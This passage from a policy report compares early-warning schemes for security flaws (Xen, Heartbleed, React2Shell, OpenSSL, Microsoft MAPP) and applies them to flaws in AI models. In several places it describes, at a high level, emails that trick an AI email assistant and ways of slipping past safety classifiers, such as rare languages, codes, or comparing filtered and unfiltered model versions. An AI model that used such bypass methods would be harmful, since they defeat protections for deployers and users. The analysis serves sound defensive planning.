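The project put the main options to a poll in 2012. Xen Project's *Disclosure process poll results* gives the 33 responses:

| Who is told before the public | Excellent | Happy | Unhappy | Terrible | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only people who help make the fix | 3 | 5 | 6 | 17 | 2 |
| Software suppliers | 8 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Suppliers and a restricted group of users | 10 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 1 |
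| Suppliers and a wide group of users | 11 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

Half the respondents called Campbell's proposal terrible. Mainly large service providers supported the restricted list, while several core developers opposed it. The wide list did best, and its opponents appeared to be split between those who thought it unfair to warn any users early and those who wanted a smaller group. The poll was small and open to anyone, but the respondents included developers and hosts of different sizes.

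The new wording replaced "large hosting providers" with "public hosting providers" and dropped the requirement that a supplier's product be widely deployed, according to Xen Project's *Security disclosure process discussion update*. The project's committers unanimously approved the new wording in 2013, according to its *Security vulnerability disclosure process accepted*.

Few companies took up the offer at first. The change history in Xen Project's *Security policy* records one new member between the decision and late September 2014. Small hosts may not have known they could now join, or may have seen no reason to.

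### XSA-108 and the reboots

XSA-108 was a flaw in Xen that allowed a guest virtual machine to crash its server or read data belonging to other guests, according to McRee's *Xen Security Advisory* (2014). Members of the Xen list learned of it in September 2014, before its planned publication on 1 October. Amazon, Rackspace and IBM's SoftLayer all rebooted machines to install the fix, eWeek reported in *The Xen Vulnerability That Rebooted the Public Cloud* (2014). Amazon restarted just under 10% of its rented computing fleet and finished on 30 September, according to AWS's *EC2 Maintenance Update II*. iTnews reported that about a quarter of Rackspace's 200,000 customers were affected and that some of its reboots took much longer than they should have.

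A host can't restart its customers' machines without telling them. In AWS's *EC2 Maintenance Update*, Amazon explained that it had to finish the restarts before a forthcoming Xen security announcement. According to iTnews' *Amazon forced to reboot EC2 to patch Xen bug*, a company blog post had given the advisory number, XSA-108, but disappeared soon after it went up.

Outsiders had already connected the reboots at Amazon and Rackspace to a Xen flaw, though they didn't know what the flaw was. On 25 September, six days before publication, Loden (2014), in *AWS EC2 us-west-2 reboot*, passed on a rumour to other network operators that the cause was XSA-108. Xen's website listed XSA-108 with the date its embargo would end. Three days later, Clift (2014), in *All Rackspace servers getting rebooted on Sunday*, linked a Rackspace notice to the same entry.

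The news also led companies to apply, and 27 joined the list between 26 September and 1 October, according to the policy's change history. SoftLayer, one of the largest hosts in the world, was added on 29 September, two days before publication. A SoftLayer customer, commenting under McRee's note, reported an hour's outage on 1 October after the company applied the patch. Alibaba joined on 30 September, along with small firms such as BitFolk, and three more companies joined on publication day. Opening the list in 2013 had therefore made small hosts eligible without protecting them, and had left some large ones unprotected too.

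Late applications also put pressure on the people who checked them. The Xen Project Security Team's *Security policy ambiguities* (2014) describes how the team searched applicants' websites for evidence that they used Xen and asked who would read mail sent to the addresses they supplied, though it could not verify the answers. When the rules were unclear, the team generally approved applicants that seemed genuine. It rejected companies that had only experimental Xen systems, makers of add-on software that relied on someone else's version of Xen, and consultants who managed other people's systems. That week might have suited an attacker posing as a small host, because the reboots had shown that the list carried valuable information and the team had little time.

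Members also read the rules differently, and some installed the fix on public servers before 1 October while others thought the policy prohibited it. Jackson, in a personal reply in that thread, acknowledged that this had caused bad feeling, since some members believed that others had broken the embargo and gained from it. On publication day Amazon could tell its customers, in AWS's *XSA Security Advisory 108* (2014), that the flaw didn't affect them and that they had nothing to do, which a host that had followed the stricter reading couldn't say. Palmer (2014), in *AWS EC2 us-west-2 reboot*, wondered why Amazon had been told early when it hadn't found the flaw, and expected any big provider without notice to be "somewhat miffed".

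A year later, Kerner (2015) judged in *How Xen Manages Security Disclosure* that the response had been orderly and had exposed users to little or no risk. That is plausible for customers whose hosts rebooted in time, but those whose hosts were not on the list were still exposed when the details came out.

### The rules since 2015

The project settled most of these questions in February 2015. Each private advisory now states whether members may install the fix during the embargo, and the standard text allows it even on servers that outsiders use (Xen Project, 2015). The security team restricts installation only if it would cause visible changes that could help someone rediscover the flaw, and it expects such cases to be rare.

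Members may also share fixes and analysis with each other, so a listed supplier can give its update early to hosts that use its version of Xen, if those hosts are also on the list. A member may tell its customers only that an issue exists, what its advisory number is and when the advisory is due to be published. If it has to restart their machines, it may also say that the restart is for a security fix and connect the restart to those public details. It must not say how serious the flaw is or which systems it affects.

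In May 2015, Hayden (2015) proposed that the project warn members before a patch existed if it couldn't guarantee them two weeks with the patch. The project adopted a version of this in June. If no patch is ready two working weeks before publication, the team now aims to send members what it knows and follow up when it has more. This is the part of Xen's policy most relevant to unpatchable weaknesses in models. An early warning gives deployers time to prepare mitigations, but if it leaks, it reveals a flaw that has no fix yet.

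The current policy admits four kinds of organisation:

- public hosting providers of any size
- suppliers of systems based on Xen
- distributors of operating systems that support Xen
- organisations that run Xen for their own use, if they have about 300,000 guests or more

The size threshold now applies only to private users. Suppliers and hosts must show that they offer the public a genuine service, with paying customers if they charge for it. A free project with two or three developers, each working on it for a few hours a week, is very likely to get in, but a lone developer who spends a few hours a month probably won't. Applicants write to a public mailing list and link to public web pages that show how they use Xen and how outsiders can report security problems to them. The team cannot accept incomplete applications, and anyone it rejects can appeal. The list now has about 75 entries,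 including Amazon, Huawei and little-known hosts.

The team usually starts by proposing that the discoverer allow one working week to prepare the advisory and patches, then two working weeks between the private warning and publication. The discoverer can insist on publishing sooner, since the project cannot prevent it. If someone is already exploiting the flaw, the team publishes at once.

Until January 2026, the discoverer decided on any change to the disclosure date after the private warning had gone out. The Security Response Team now decides, so that list members can't press an individual to extend or shorten the embargo. The change came from Beulich's *Embargo control and crediting of discoverer* (2025). In 2012 Beulich had worried that list members would press a team with this authority too, and Campbell had replied that a team would resist better than a discoverer. The events of 2012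 support Campbell, because the team held out against pressure on its members' employers, while the discoverer's side gave way within hours. But that is only one case, and some of the team's members still work for companies with an interest in the date.

### What early installation reveals

Like linux-distros, Xen doesn't let a distributor quietly ship a fix to ordinary customers during an embargo. But it normally lets a host protect all its own servers, which linux-distros almost never allows.

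Joanna Rutkowska (2012), in *Security discussion*, pointed out that if Amazon patches its systems quietly, outsiders learn little because they can't see the programs running on its machines. Rutkowska was more concerned that a member of the list might sell details of a flaw, which would be much harder to detect. Lars Kurth, who managed the Xen community, said in 2014 that reverse engineering had not been an issue with XSA-108, but warned that a flaw in a component that customers could reach might be different.

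Installing a fix quietly still leaves clues. Cox warned that attackers watch for waves of reboots and would eventually notice a host that became immune to an exploit implausibly fast. With XSA-108, outsiders could learn from the reboots and notices that Xen had a serious flaw, when its details would appear, and that fewer than one in ten of Amazon's machines needed the fix. In 2014, that was not nearly enough to build an exploit. It would probably help an attacker more today, since Xen's source code is public and AI agents can work from such hints.

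The three cloud companies in the email example could avoid the most obvious of these clues, because they can add a filter without restarting anyone's machine or sending a notice. But the filter changes how the assistant responds, and anyone with an account can test it. An attacker who had downloaded the weights could send the same emails to both versions and look for those that only the cloud version blocked. Xen's team forbids early installation when it creates this kind of visible difference. The team expects this to be rare with a hypervisor, but it would probably be common with filters on models. The attacker would still need some idea of which emails to try, so the companies would have good reason to say nothing about the filter until the advisory came out.

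## Large web hosts warned first in Heartbleed and React2Shell

Heartbleed in 2014 and React2Shell in 2025 were flaws that exposed much of the web. In each case, the few people who knew about the flaw chose which large companies to warn early. They had no rules like those for joining Xen's list, which hosting companies could read before they needed a warning. Most of the companies they warned were hosts or content delivery networks, which sit between a website and its visitors and can block dangerous requests.

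### Who knew about Heartbleed

Heartbleed (CVE-2014-0160) was a flaw in OpenSSL, an open source library that many web servers use to encrypt traffic. It let anyone read up to 64 kilobytes of a vulnerable server's memory with each request. The memory could contain passwords or the private key that proves a site's identity, so site owners had to replace the key as well as install the fix.

Much of the table below comes from a *Sydney Morning Herald* timeline, as bennyboy64 summarised it in *Heartbleed Disclosure Timeline Revealed*. The domain record comes from Solar Designer (2014).

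| Date in 2014 | Event |
|---|---|
| By 21 March | Google finds the flaw. |
| About 31 March | Cloudflare, a content delivery network, learns of it. |
| 1 April | Google tells OpenSSL. |
| 3 April | Codenomicon, a Finnish security testing company, finds the same flaw. |
| 5 April | Codenomicon registers the web address heartbleed.com. |
| 7 April, early hours | Red Hat alerts SUSE, Debian, FreeBSD and ALT Linux. |
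| 7 April, a few hours later | Finland's national cyber security centre passes Codenomicon's finding to OpenSSL. |
| 7 April, 17:27 UTC | OpenSSL publishes its advisory. |
| 7 April, 18:00 UTC | Cloudflare publishes a blog post about having fixed the flaw early. |
| 9 April | OpenSSL had originally planned to publish on this date. |

Google took at least 11 days to tell OpenSSL, the project that had to release the fix. Meanwhile, some of the web's largest companies, including Akamai, Facebook and Cloudflare, fixed their own services before the advisory, according to the security company Secunia in Information Security Buzz. Amazon and Yahoo were also among the largest but got no warning, so size alone doesn't explain who was warned, and no published rule does either.

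The Illawarra Mercury's *Google selfish over Heartbleed security bug disclosure* reports that many security specialists were angry. Willy Susilo, a professor at the University of Wollongong, called Google "very selfish in this particular instance". The risk of a leak gave Google a reason to limit how many people knew, but it doesn't justify keeping the news from OpenSSL while Google protected its own servers.

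The Linux distributions got little more warning than the public. Four had a few hours' notice, while Ubuntu and Gentoo asked for details and didn't receive them in time. The distributions would have had about two days if OpenSSL had kept to its planned date, but Codenomicon's finding probably persuaded the project to publish at once. The faulty code had been public for two years before two teams found the flaw within two weeks of each other. A leak from one of the companies Google knew could in principle have guided Codenomicon, but no evidence of one has emerged.

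The excluded sites may not have suffered many attacks during the secret period, since traffic recorded at four sites contains no sign of exploitation before the advisory. But they began the repair only when attackers could also read about the flaw. A full repair included replacing the site's security certificates. Of the sites still vulnerable 48 hours after the advisory, only 10% did this within the next month, and 14% of those kept the old private key, which made the new certificate useless.

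### Filters before the React2Shell advisory

React is a library for building web pages, created by Meta. One part of it, React Server Components, runs on the website's server, and the popular framework Next.js depends on it. React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182) was a flaw in React Server Components that let an attacker run code on the server with a single crafted request, without logging in. It received the maximum severity score of 10.

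React (2025) gives the official timeline. Lachlan Davidson, an independent researcher, reported the flaw to Meta on 29 November. Meta confirmed it the next day. On 1 December the React team had a fix and began working with hosting companies and open source projects to test it and prepare mitigations. The public advisory and the fix came out on 3 December.

Vercel, the company that maintains Next.js, seems to have started contacting others somewhat earlier. CyberScoop's *Inside Vercel’s sleep-deprived race to contain React2Shell* reports that Vercel began coordinating with cloud providers within hours of Davidson's report. Its chief technology officer, Talha Tariq, relied on personal relationships with security leaders at Google, Microsoft, Amazon and elsewhere, so eleven years after Heartbleed, a host's chance of an early warning could still depend on whom its staff knew. Tariq told CyberScoop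 that the industry needed a more sustainable way to coordinate.

The main mitigation was a web application firewall, which inspects requests before they reach a website and blocks those that match known attacks. Cloudflare (2025) switched on a rule against the flaw at 17:00 GMT on 2 December for every customer whose traffic passed through its firewall, including those on free plans. Meta had told the finders that the advisory would appear about 22 hours later, at 7 a.m. Pacific time on 3 December. To avoid revealing the target, Cloudflare first described the rule only as blocking a general class of attack. Cloudflare's *WAF Release* (2025) records that the company added React's name after the advisory.

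Fastly, another content delivery network, also released a filter on 2 December and later turned it on by default, according to its *CVE-2025-55182 virtual patch enabled by default* (2025). Vercel's *React2Shell Security Bulletin* (2025) says that the company designed filters with the React team and installed them for all its users before the announcement. Tariq's account suggests that Amazon had early notice too. AWS's *CVE-2025-55182* (2025), published on the evening of 3 December, announced that the company's standard filter now covered the flaw, but did not say when Amazon had learned of the flaw or installed the rule.

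These filters attracted far less attention than the reboots that preceded the Xen advisory in 2014. Cloudflare saw no attempt to exploit the flaw between the installation of its filter and the advisory. It could see only its own customers' traffic, but this is reasonable evidence that the flaw stayed secret for the few days necessary.

The finders also used the waiting time to prepare. Davidson's research partner, who writes as sylvie, scanned 4 million web domains and found that about 2% ran some version of Next.js. The hosting company Hetzner complained about the scans. Davidson and sylvie then built a database of vulnerable sites belonging to companies that pay for reports of flaws, so that they could claim rewards once the advisory was out. They had signed an agreement not to share anything that would help others build the exploit, and they waited for publication before testing any company's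 site. But a dishonest insider could have prepared the same list and attacked every site on it as soon as the embargo ended.

### Attacks, bypasses and an outage

Attacks began within hours of the advisory. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* describes early probes from infrastructure associated with Asian hacking groups, and The Record reports that Amazon identified several groups linked to the Chinese state. Many of the first attempts may have failed, because a fake exploit was circulating that day and some reputable sites reported it as real. The first working public exploit appeared about 30 hours after the advisory (Davidson, *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, 2025). On the afternoon of 4 December, US Eastern time, Rapid7 confirmed that it worked (*React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, 2025).

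The filters worked well at first, even against the people who knew the flaw best. Davidson and sylvie immediately broke into a few unprotected sites but then ran out of easy targets because so many others were behind Cloudflare or Vercel. They spent about ten hours trying to disguise the attack from Cloudflare's filter. That night they found a simpler method, which worked because the filter inspected only the beginning of a long request while the server behind it processed all of it. They used this method against several companies with reward programmes and reported it to Cloudflare the same night.

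Cloudflare's attempt to close this kind of gap led to its outage on 5 December. According to Cloudflare (2025), its filter had held up to 128 kilobytes of each request in memory for inspection. The company began gradually raising this limit to 1 megabyte, the default in Next.js, so that the filter could inspect everything the server would accept. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so engineers switched it off through a system that updates every server within seconds. Switching it off triggered an old programming error on part of the network. For about 25 minutes from 08:47 UTC, sites accounting for about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare handles returned errors.

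The outage therefore resulted from the React2Shell mitigation work, though neither an attacker nor the original filter caused it. Cloudflare doesn't name the report that prompted the change, but the sizes match those in sylvie's account, so the finders' bypass was probably at least part of the reason. If someone had found the gap during the embargo, Cloudflare might have been able to close it less hastily. But the filter got its most thorough testing after many outsiders knew what it was supposed to stop.

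Vercel paid for that testing, offering up to $50,000 from 5 December for each new way past its filter. CyberScoop reports that 116 researchers took part and that Vercel paid $1 million for 20 distinct techniques, though sylvie counts 23. Vercel kept adding rules as the reports came in. Sylvie also found that a site on Vercel had no effective protection behind the filter, despite the company's assurances, and objected to public claims by Vercel's chief executive that the firewall fully protected vulnerable sites. Sylvie earned money from the contest and so had an interest in the filter's weaknesses, but Vercel itself admitted in its bulletin that attackers had found bypasses and that no set of rules could cover every variant.

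The available figures can't show precisely how much harm the filters prevented. Cloudflare's rules matched 582 million requests between 3 and 11 December, but several of the most active scanning tools appear to have belonged to security companies checking for vulnerable sites. Vercel gives a more informative count, crediting the bounty work with helping it block more than 6 million attempts against environments still running vulnerable versions of Next.js. By mid-December, Palo Alto Networks had confirmed that attacks had directly affected more than 60 organisations, and the true number was probably higher.

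### What self-hosted sites could do

A company that ran its own Next.js site and had no early warning could take no specific action against the flaw until 3 December. It then had about 30 hours to install the corrected version, which Vercel called the only complete fix, before the working exploit became public. Vercel advised anyone whose site was online and unpatched at 1 p.m. Pacific time on 4 December to replace the site's passwords and keys, since an intruder might already have copied them. The next day, Vercel released a tool that updated affected projects automatically.

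Some companies missed that window, and more than one attacker could find the same site. *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), from Japan's computer emergency response team, JPCERT/CC, describes a case in which several groups exploited the flaw within a short period and caused separate incidents at the same time, one of which defaced the website.

A company that couldn't update immediately could route its traffic through Cloudflare, even on a free plan. Amazon also published a filter rule that its customers could install themselves, and other site owners could have adapted it for their own firewalls. But the rule described what a malicious request looked like, and people working with the first public exploit's author told sylvie that it had given them an important clue. This is secondhand, and those researchers might have succeeded soon anyway, since the corrected code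 was already public. Still, attackers can study any filter that outsiders have to install themselves.

Some security companies protect their free users more slowly. In July 2026, WordPress released a fix for wp2shell, a flaw that let attackers run code on a website without logging in. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) reports that the company's paying customers received a filter the same day, while its free users had to wait 30 days. Attacks began within hours. Free users could still install WordPress's fix, so the delay hurt mainly those who were slow to update. If a model developer distributed filters in the same way and had no corrected model to offer, firms waiting for the filter would have no such fix to install.

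### Web filters and safety classifiers

A safety classifier in front of a flawed model does much the same job as the React2Shell filters. A host can add either without waiting for thousands of customers to act. Cloudflare, for example, can send a new rule to its whole network in under 30 seconds.

An attacker can also get past either a filter or a classifier with input that it interprets differently from the system it protects. Hacktron's *$170k in Bypasses* describes Vercel's contest as a search for these differences. Vercel had an advantage over most filter companies because its customers' servers run fairly uniform software, so it could make the filter interpret requests as the servers do. A language model may correctly interpret an instruction in a rare language or a simple code that a classifier misses. A developer that hosts its own model has an advantage similar to Vercel's because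 it can test the classifier against that model. This is harder for a cloud company that rents out dozens of models.

But dangerous web requests are often easier to recognise than dangerous text. A React2Shell attack needed a peculiar data structure that ordinary visitors had little reason to send. An email that tricks an AI assistant can be in plain English, and a filter strict enough to catch every version would also block real customers who ask for a message to be forwarded. Web companies sometimes face this problem too. In May 2026, the React team and Vercel disclosed another group of flaws. Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026) says the company had "minimal advance notice" and was still investigating whether it could filter three of the most serious flaws without breaking customers' applications. It couldn't filter several of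 the others.

Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs customers' code on Cloudflare's machines, was immune to React2Shell because its programming environment lacked a function that the exploit needed. This protection didn't depend on recognising the attack. Removing the email assistant's ability to forward messages would work similarly, because an attacker who got past the filter still couldn't steal the customer's mail by having it forwarded.

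The most important difference is that React had a fix before Cloudflare switched on its filter, so the filter only had to protect each site until its owner installed the corrected version. Vercel's *Security Bulletins* in October and November 2026 still describe filters for newer flaws as no replacement for patching. If a model's weakness can't be patched, the classifier may have to block attacks for months or indefinitely, and people will keep searching for bypasses as long as the model is in use. Vercel spent $1 million on a contest that lasted about a week, but a developer without a fix might have to keep paying for tests. An early warning to cloud providers would give that developer a head start on attackers, but the effort to block them would have no clear end.

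### Announcing a flaw without its details

An incident involving cPanel, software that hosting companies use to manage customers' websites, shows how FIRST's middle option, announcing a flaw without its details, can work over a single day. At 17:05 UTC on 28 April 2026, cPanel posted a public notice, distributed mainly through its feed for hosting providers. It disclosed only that attackers could get past the login. rfxn's *cpanel sessionscribe field notes* describe how one team responded, starting with broad filter rules. cPanel released the corrected software four and a half hours after the notice, and the team took it apart, identified the flaw and wrote narrower rules that evening. A public exploit appeared 27 hours after the notice.

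That team used its head start well, but it needed the skill to analyse the update, and an equally skilled attacker could have analysed it just as fast. A small host could at least have asked someone to stay late and install the fix. A notice with few details works best before the fix is released, because the fix can reveal the details that the notice left out, as it did with Dirty Frag.

OpenSSL uses a longer version of this method. It published a security policy in September 2014, five months after Heartbleed. Before a security release, it announces the date and the severity of the worst flaw but gives the public no technical details. Makers of general-purpose operating systems can receive details and fixes for serious flaws a few days early, so the public notice supplements a private warning. OpenSSL also told recipients not to advertise their early access as a reason to choose their products,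 which rules out the kind of publicity Cloudflare sought half an hour after the Heartbleed advisory.

On 25 October 2022, OpenSSL announced that version 3.0.7 would be released on 1 November and would fix a flaw it rated critical, its highest rating. Many companies still used the older 1.1.1 version, which didn't have the flaw. Companies could spend the week finding out which of their machines ran version 3.0, including any where a supplier had installed it without telling them. OpenSSL lowered the rating to high when it released the fix, after organisations that had examined the flaw during the week reported that memory protections and memory layout on common platforms made it unlikely that an attacker could run code.

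Companies had kept staff on standby for a critical flaw, but the flaw turned out to be less urgent. An inventory of OpenSSL versions remains useful after a false alarm, but repeated false alarms would probably make companies slower to respond. A developer that announces a model flaw before fully investigating it would run the same risk. The notice also let attackers narrow their search to code that was in version 3.0 but not in 1.1.1. That was a modest hint in 2022 but would probably be more useful now.

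Google Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, including Google's own, gives makers the customary 90 days before it publishes the details of a flaw. Under a trial that Willis (2025) announced in July, the team also publishes who received the report, which product it concerns, when the team sent it and when the 90 days end, about a week after reporting the flaw. Willis wanted to shorten the time between a supplier finishing a fix and other companies adding it to the products they sell. For example, a phone maker that sees an entry for its graphics chip can ask the supplier about the coming fix.

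Willis promised not to release anything that would materially help an attacker find a flaw. Google Project Zero was still running the trial in November 2026, publishing the same four facts about each open report. On 3 November, the team's live list, *Reporting Transparency*, had 44 open reports within their deadlines, 30 of them about Apple's code for handling images. Attackers have long studied that code, so the list may not have helped them much, but they could learn where to start looking from a similar cluster of reports about an obscure product.

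It is also hard to tell whether the trial has sped up fixes for users. The team tries to record when each fix first reached a user's device, but that date is unknown for 46 of the 57 fixed flaws on the 2026 list. Another six flaws had passed their deadlines without a fix, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products.

Sparse notice helps a small deployer only if it is specific enough to act on. In the email example, a firm that learned of a serious flaw in email assistants could limit its assistant to drafting replies until the filter arrived. But attackers would also know to test emails. If the developer announced only "a serious flaw in the model", attackers would learn less, but the firm would have to guess which of its products to restrict.

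## Leaks from Microsoft's early-warning programme

Since 2008, Microsoft has told members of the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) about flaws in its products shortly before it publishes the patches. The members are security companies that make antivirus software, network filters and similar products. They can't repair Windows, but they can update their own products to block attacks on it, which protects customers who are slow to install the patch.

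A list like this could protect deployers that a model's developer can't identify. In the email example, many of the firms that downloaded the weights probably buy email security from one of a few suppliers. A supplier that knew about the trick could stop the malicious emails before any assistant read them.

### Tiers and membership

Microsoft releases most patches on the second Tuesday of each month, and a member's tier determines how early it hears about them. Microsoft currently has four tiers:

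| Tier | Notice before the patches | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours | Companies with a legal duty to report flaws |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | Companies with no such duty |
| ANS (Advance Notification Service) | 5 days | Experienced members that share data on threats |
| Validate | Not published | Invited companies that test Microsoft's guidance |

To join, a company must sign a non-disclosure agreement and sell products that block attacks on Microsoft's customers. It must write its own protections, show that it can keep the information safe, and declare any duty to report flaws to others. Companies that make attack tools can't join, even if the tools are for testing a customer's defences. Members send Microsoft feedback 10 days after each release, and 30 days after it they report which flaws they covered and how their protections performed. Microsoft can suspend or expel members that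 don't meet these requirements.

Companies apply through a Microsoft website, whereas applicants to the Linux and Xen lists have to make their case in public. Microsoft does publish the members' names. It also lets them advertise their membership, which OpenSSL discourages.

The longest lead time has grown. Every member originally got one day's notice. In 2013, Microsoft increased this to three days for some trusted members, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft announces MAPP overhaul*. It later extended their notice to five days. By 2025, the earliest notice went out two weeks ahead, according to Dustin Childs in SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak*. Childs works for the Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of flaws from researchers and passes them to the companies responsible.

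### The Remote Desktop leak of 2012

On 13 March 2012, Microsoft patched a flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling a computer over a network. Two days later it learned that code for crashing unpatched machines was public. In *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020* (2012), Microsoft acknowledged that the code's details appeared to match the information that members of MAPP, its early-warning programme, had received.

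The researcher Luigi Auriemma recognised some of his own code in the leaked program. Dark Reading's *Microsoft Slams Windows Exploit Code Disclosure* reports that the program also contained the text "MSRC11678", which pointed to the Microsoft Security Response Center, and had a build date of November 2011. The Zero Day Initiative denied being the source. The MSRC label made it very likely that the code had passed through Microsoft, but it didn't show whether a programme member or someone at Microsoft had leaked it.

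In May, Microsoft removed Hangzhou DPTech, a Chinese network security company, from the programme. Wee (2012) announced in *MAPP Update* that an investigation into the leak had found DPTech broke its non-disclosure agreement. Microsoft would not explain how it had traced the breach or exactly what DPTech had done, according to Network Computing's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor After Windows Exploit Leak*.

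This is the only one of the three episodes in which Microsoft publicly blamed a member. Outsiders can't check the finding, and Microsoft had a reason to blame a member, because its own staff were the other obvious suspects. It is also unknown whether DPTech acted deliberately. The known damage was limited, because the code became public after the patch and Microsoft knew of no public version that could take over a machine.

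### The Exchange attacks of 2021

Exchange is Microsoft's email server software, which many organisations run on their own machines. Most of the dates below come from KrebsOnSecurity (2021), but the date of the notice to members comes from Cybersecurity Help's *Microsoft investigates potential PoC code leak through partners*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*.

| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
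| 3 January | Earliest attack that the security company Volexity later found in its records |
| 5 January | The security company DEVCORE reports two of the flaws to Microsoft. |
| 27 January and 2 February | Dubex and Volexity report attacks to Microsoft. |
| 23 February | Microsoft sends test code to some MAPP members. |
| 26–27 February | Attackers begin scanning the whole internet for vulnerable servers. |
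| 2 March | Microsoft releases the patches. |
| 9 March | Microsoft had originally planned to release them on this date. |

Suspicion fell on MAPP because the mass attack began three days after the notice. Gizmodo, summarising the *Journal*, reports that the programme had about 80 members, around 10 of them in China, and that only some members received the test code. Microsoft wouldn't say whether any Chinese companies were among the recipients. It saw "no indications" of a leak from inside the company. Its investigators were considering whether a partner had leaked the information "inadvertently or on purpose", according to Security Affairs' *Is there a link between Microsoft Exchange exploits and PoC code*.

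A MAPP leak can't have started the campaign, because attackers were already using the flaws seven weeks before the notice. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025) reprints a Bloomberg report that Microsoft suspected at least two Chinese MAPP members of leaks that led to the hacking. At most, such leaks could explain why the attacks spread so quickly in late February. But the original attackers could also have shared their method with others, or heard that a patch was coming and hurried to use the flaws while they still worked. A leak of the patch's release date alone would have been enough to cause that rush.

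The embargo also covered flaws that some attackers already knew about. Xen's team publishes at once in that situation, but Microsoft planned to wait more than a month after Dubex and Volexity had reported attacks. An early advisory would have told more attackers about flaws that had no patch yet, but it would also have let organisations restrict access to their servers before the mass attack. Many organisations were slow to act even after the patches came out, and a week later about 100,000 of some 400,000 Exchange servers were still unpatched.

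### The SharePoint attacks of 2025

SharePoint is Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. In May 2025, researchers discovered two serious flaws in it. The flaws affected only copies that customers ran on their own servers, not Microsoft's hosted service.

MAPP members received notices on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to BusinessWorld's *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*. Microsoft released the patches on 8 July, so the notices went out two weeks, five days and one day ahead, which fits the programme's tiers. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) dates the earliest known attempts to exploit the flaws to 7 July and names three groups based in China, two of them working for the state. The patches were incomplete, and attackers got past them. Attackers broke into more than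 400 government agencies and companies, including the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. China denied involvement.

Childs concluded that "a leak happened here somewhere". In Slashdot's *Did a Vendor's Leak Help Attackers Exploit Microsoft's SharePoint Servers?*, he points to the timing and to the attackers' ability to get past a patch released a day after the attacks began. Both are consistent with a leak, but neither rules out other explanations.

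The timing is weaker evidence of a leak than it looks. Microsoft routinely sends notices before its monthly patches, so an attack in the last days before a patch will usually come after a notice. The patches came at least 38 and at most 68 days after the discovery in May. If attackers had found the flaws independently and struck on a random day in that period, the chance that they struck after the first notice would still have been between a fifth and just over a third.

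The bypass could have come from someone who knew in advance what the patch would change, or from attackers who studied the patch after 8 July and found what it missed. Microsoft describes the attempts of 7 July as attacks on the original flaws, and its account doesn't establish that they would have worked against the patch. One group began installing ransomware through the flaws on 18 July.

ProPublica raised another possibility when it reported that Microsoft engineers in China had maintained SharePoint for years, including the version that came under attack. It found no evidence that they played any part. Microsoft said that an engineer in the United States supervised the team and that it was already moving the work elsewhere. In August 2025 the company said only that there were "multiple working theories on the cause".

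### Why leaks are hard to trace

An attack can show that someone knew about a flaw, but it seldom shows how they learned of it. Members may also have lost the information without knowing it. Ryan Naraine, a security journalist, warned when the programme began that a member's employee might sell the information. In *Microsoft should suspend (then rethink) MAPP* (Security Conversations, 2021), he added that states might hack security companies or place people inside them. An intruder had already read the Linux distributions' embargoed emails on their old mailing list, vendor-sec.

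| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| A member passed the information on. | Code copied from the member's notice, or a record of the member sending it |
| An intruder read a member's mail. | Traces of a break-in at the member |
| Attackers found the flaw independently. | Attacks before the first notice, or an exploit built differently from the test code |
| Attackers worked backwards from a patch or filter. | No attacks until the patch or filter was available |

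Even these clues can be misleading. An attacker can rewrite stolen code to make it look independent, and two people who exploit the same flaw may independently write similar code. The earliest known attack may not be the first. Volexity initially spotted the Exchange attacks on 6 January, then later found traces from 3 January. In March 2021 Microsoft was reportedly investigating how attackers had obtained the exploit that DEVCORE had sent it. An exact match between the attackers' code and DEVCORE's would suggest copying, but the attackers could have got the code from DEVCORE, Microsoft or a MAPP member.

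Much of the evidence of a break-in is on the member's own systems. The member may not have kept that evidence, and may not want to admit that it lost a customer's or partner's secrets. Linux-distros at least requires its members to investigate and report a leak.

### A legal duty to tell the state

Since 2021, Chinese law has required any company or researcher that identifies a flaw to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours, according to Claims Journal. A company that learns of a flaw from Microsoft hasn't identified it itself, so the duty may not strictly apply. Microsoft still treats programme members in countries with such laws as obliged to report.

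The length of the notice affects whether these members must report a flaw before its patch is public. A member told five days before the patch would have to inform the ministry at least three days before it. With 24 hours' notice, the deadline would fall a day after the patch was public, so the member could obey the law without breaking the embargo. But the law sets only the latest time for a report, and officials could ask for one sooner. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, told Bloomberg that Chinese members "have to respond to incentives from the government".

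Companies are normally admitted to a list like this for being competent and honest. But if the law requires a member to pass on what it learns, even an honest company must break either the law or its agreement with Microsoft, and the threat of expulsion doesn't change its legal position. Microsoft's policy therefore restricts companies for a risk that comes from their country's law, even if their own record is clean. However, a report to a ministry is not the same as a report to hackers, and nobody has publicly shown that information took this route in any of the three episodes.

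Microsoft restricted these members but did not remove them. From July 2025 they no longer received test code, and Microsoft said they would get a general description when the patches came out. Under the current rules, they can get the description six hours before the patches. Microsoft still listed Alibaba, Baidu and several other Chinese companies as members in November 2026.

A model developer with deployers in China would face a similar choice. Leaving them off the early-warning list would delay protection for their customers, but a detailed warning might also reach the Chinese government. The location of the developer's own staff matters too, because restrictions on outside companies wouldn't cover employees who are subject to the same law.

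### Remedies

Microsoft has said publicly that it can expel members, sorts them into tiers, and gives some of them shorter notice and less detail. It calls its other precautions "confidential", so outsiders can judge only part of what it does.

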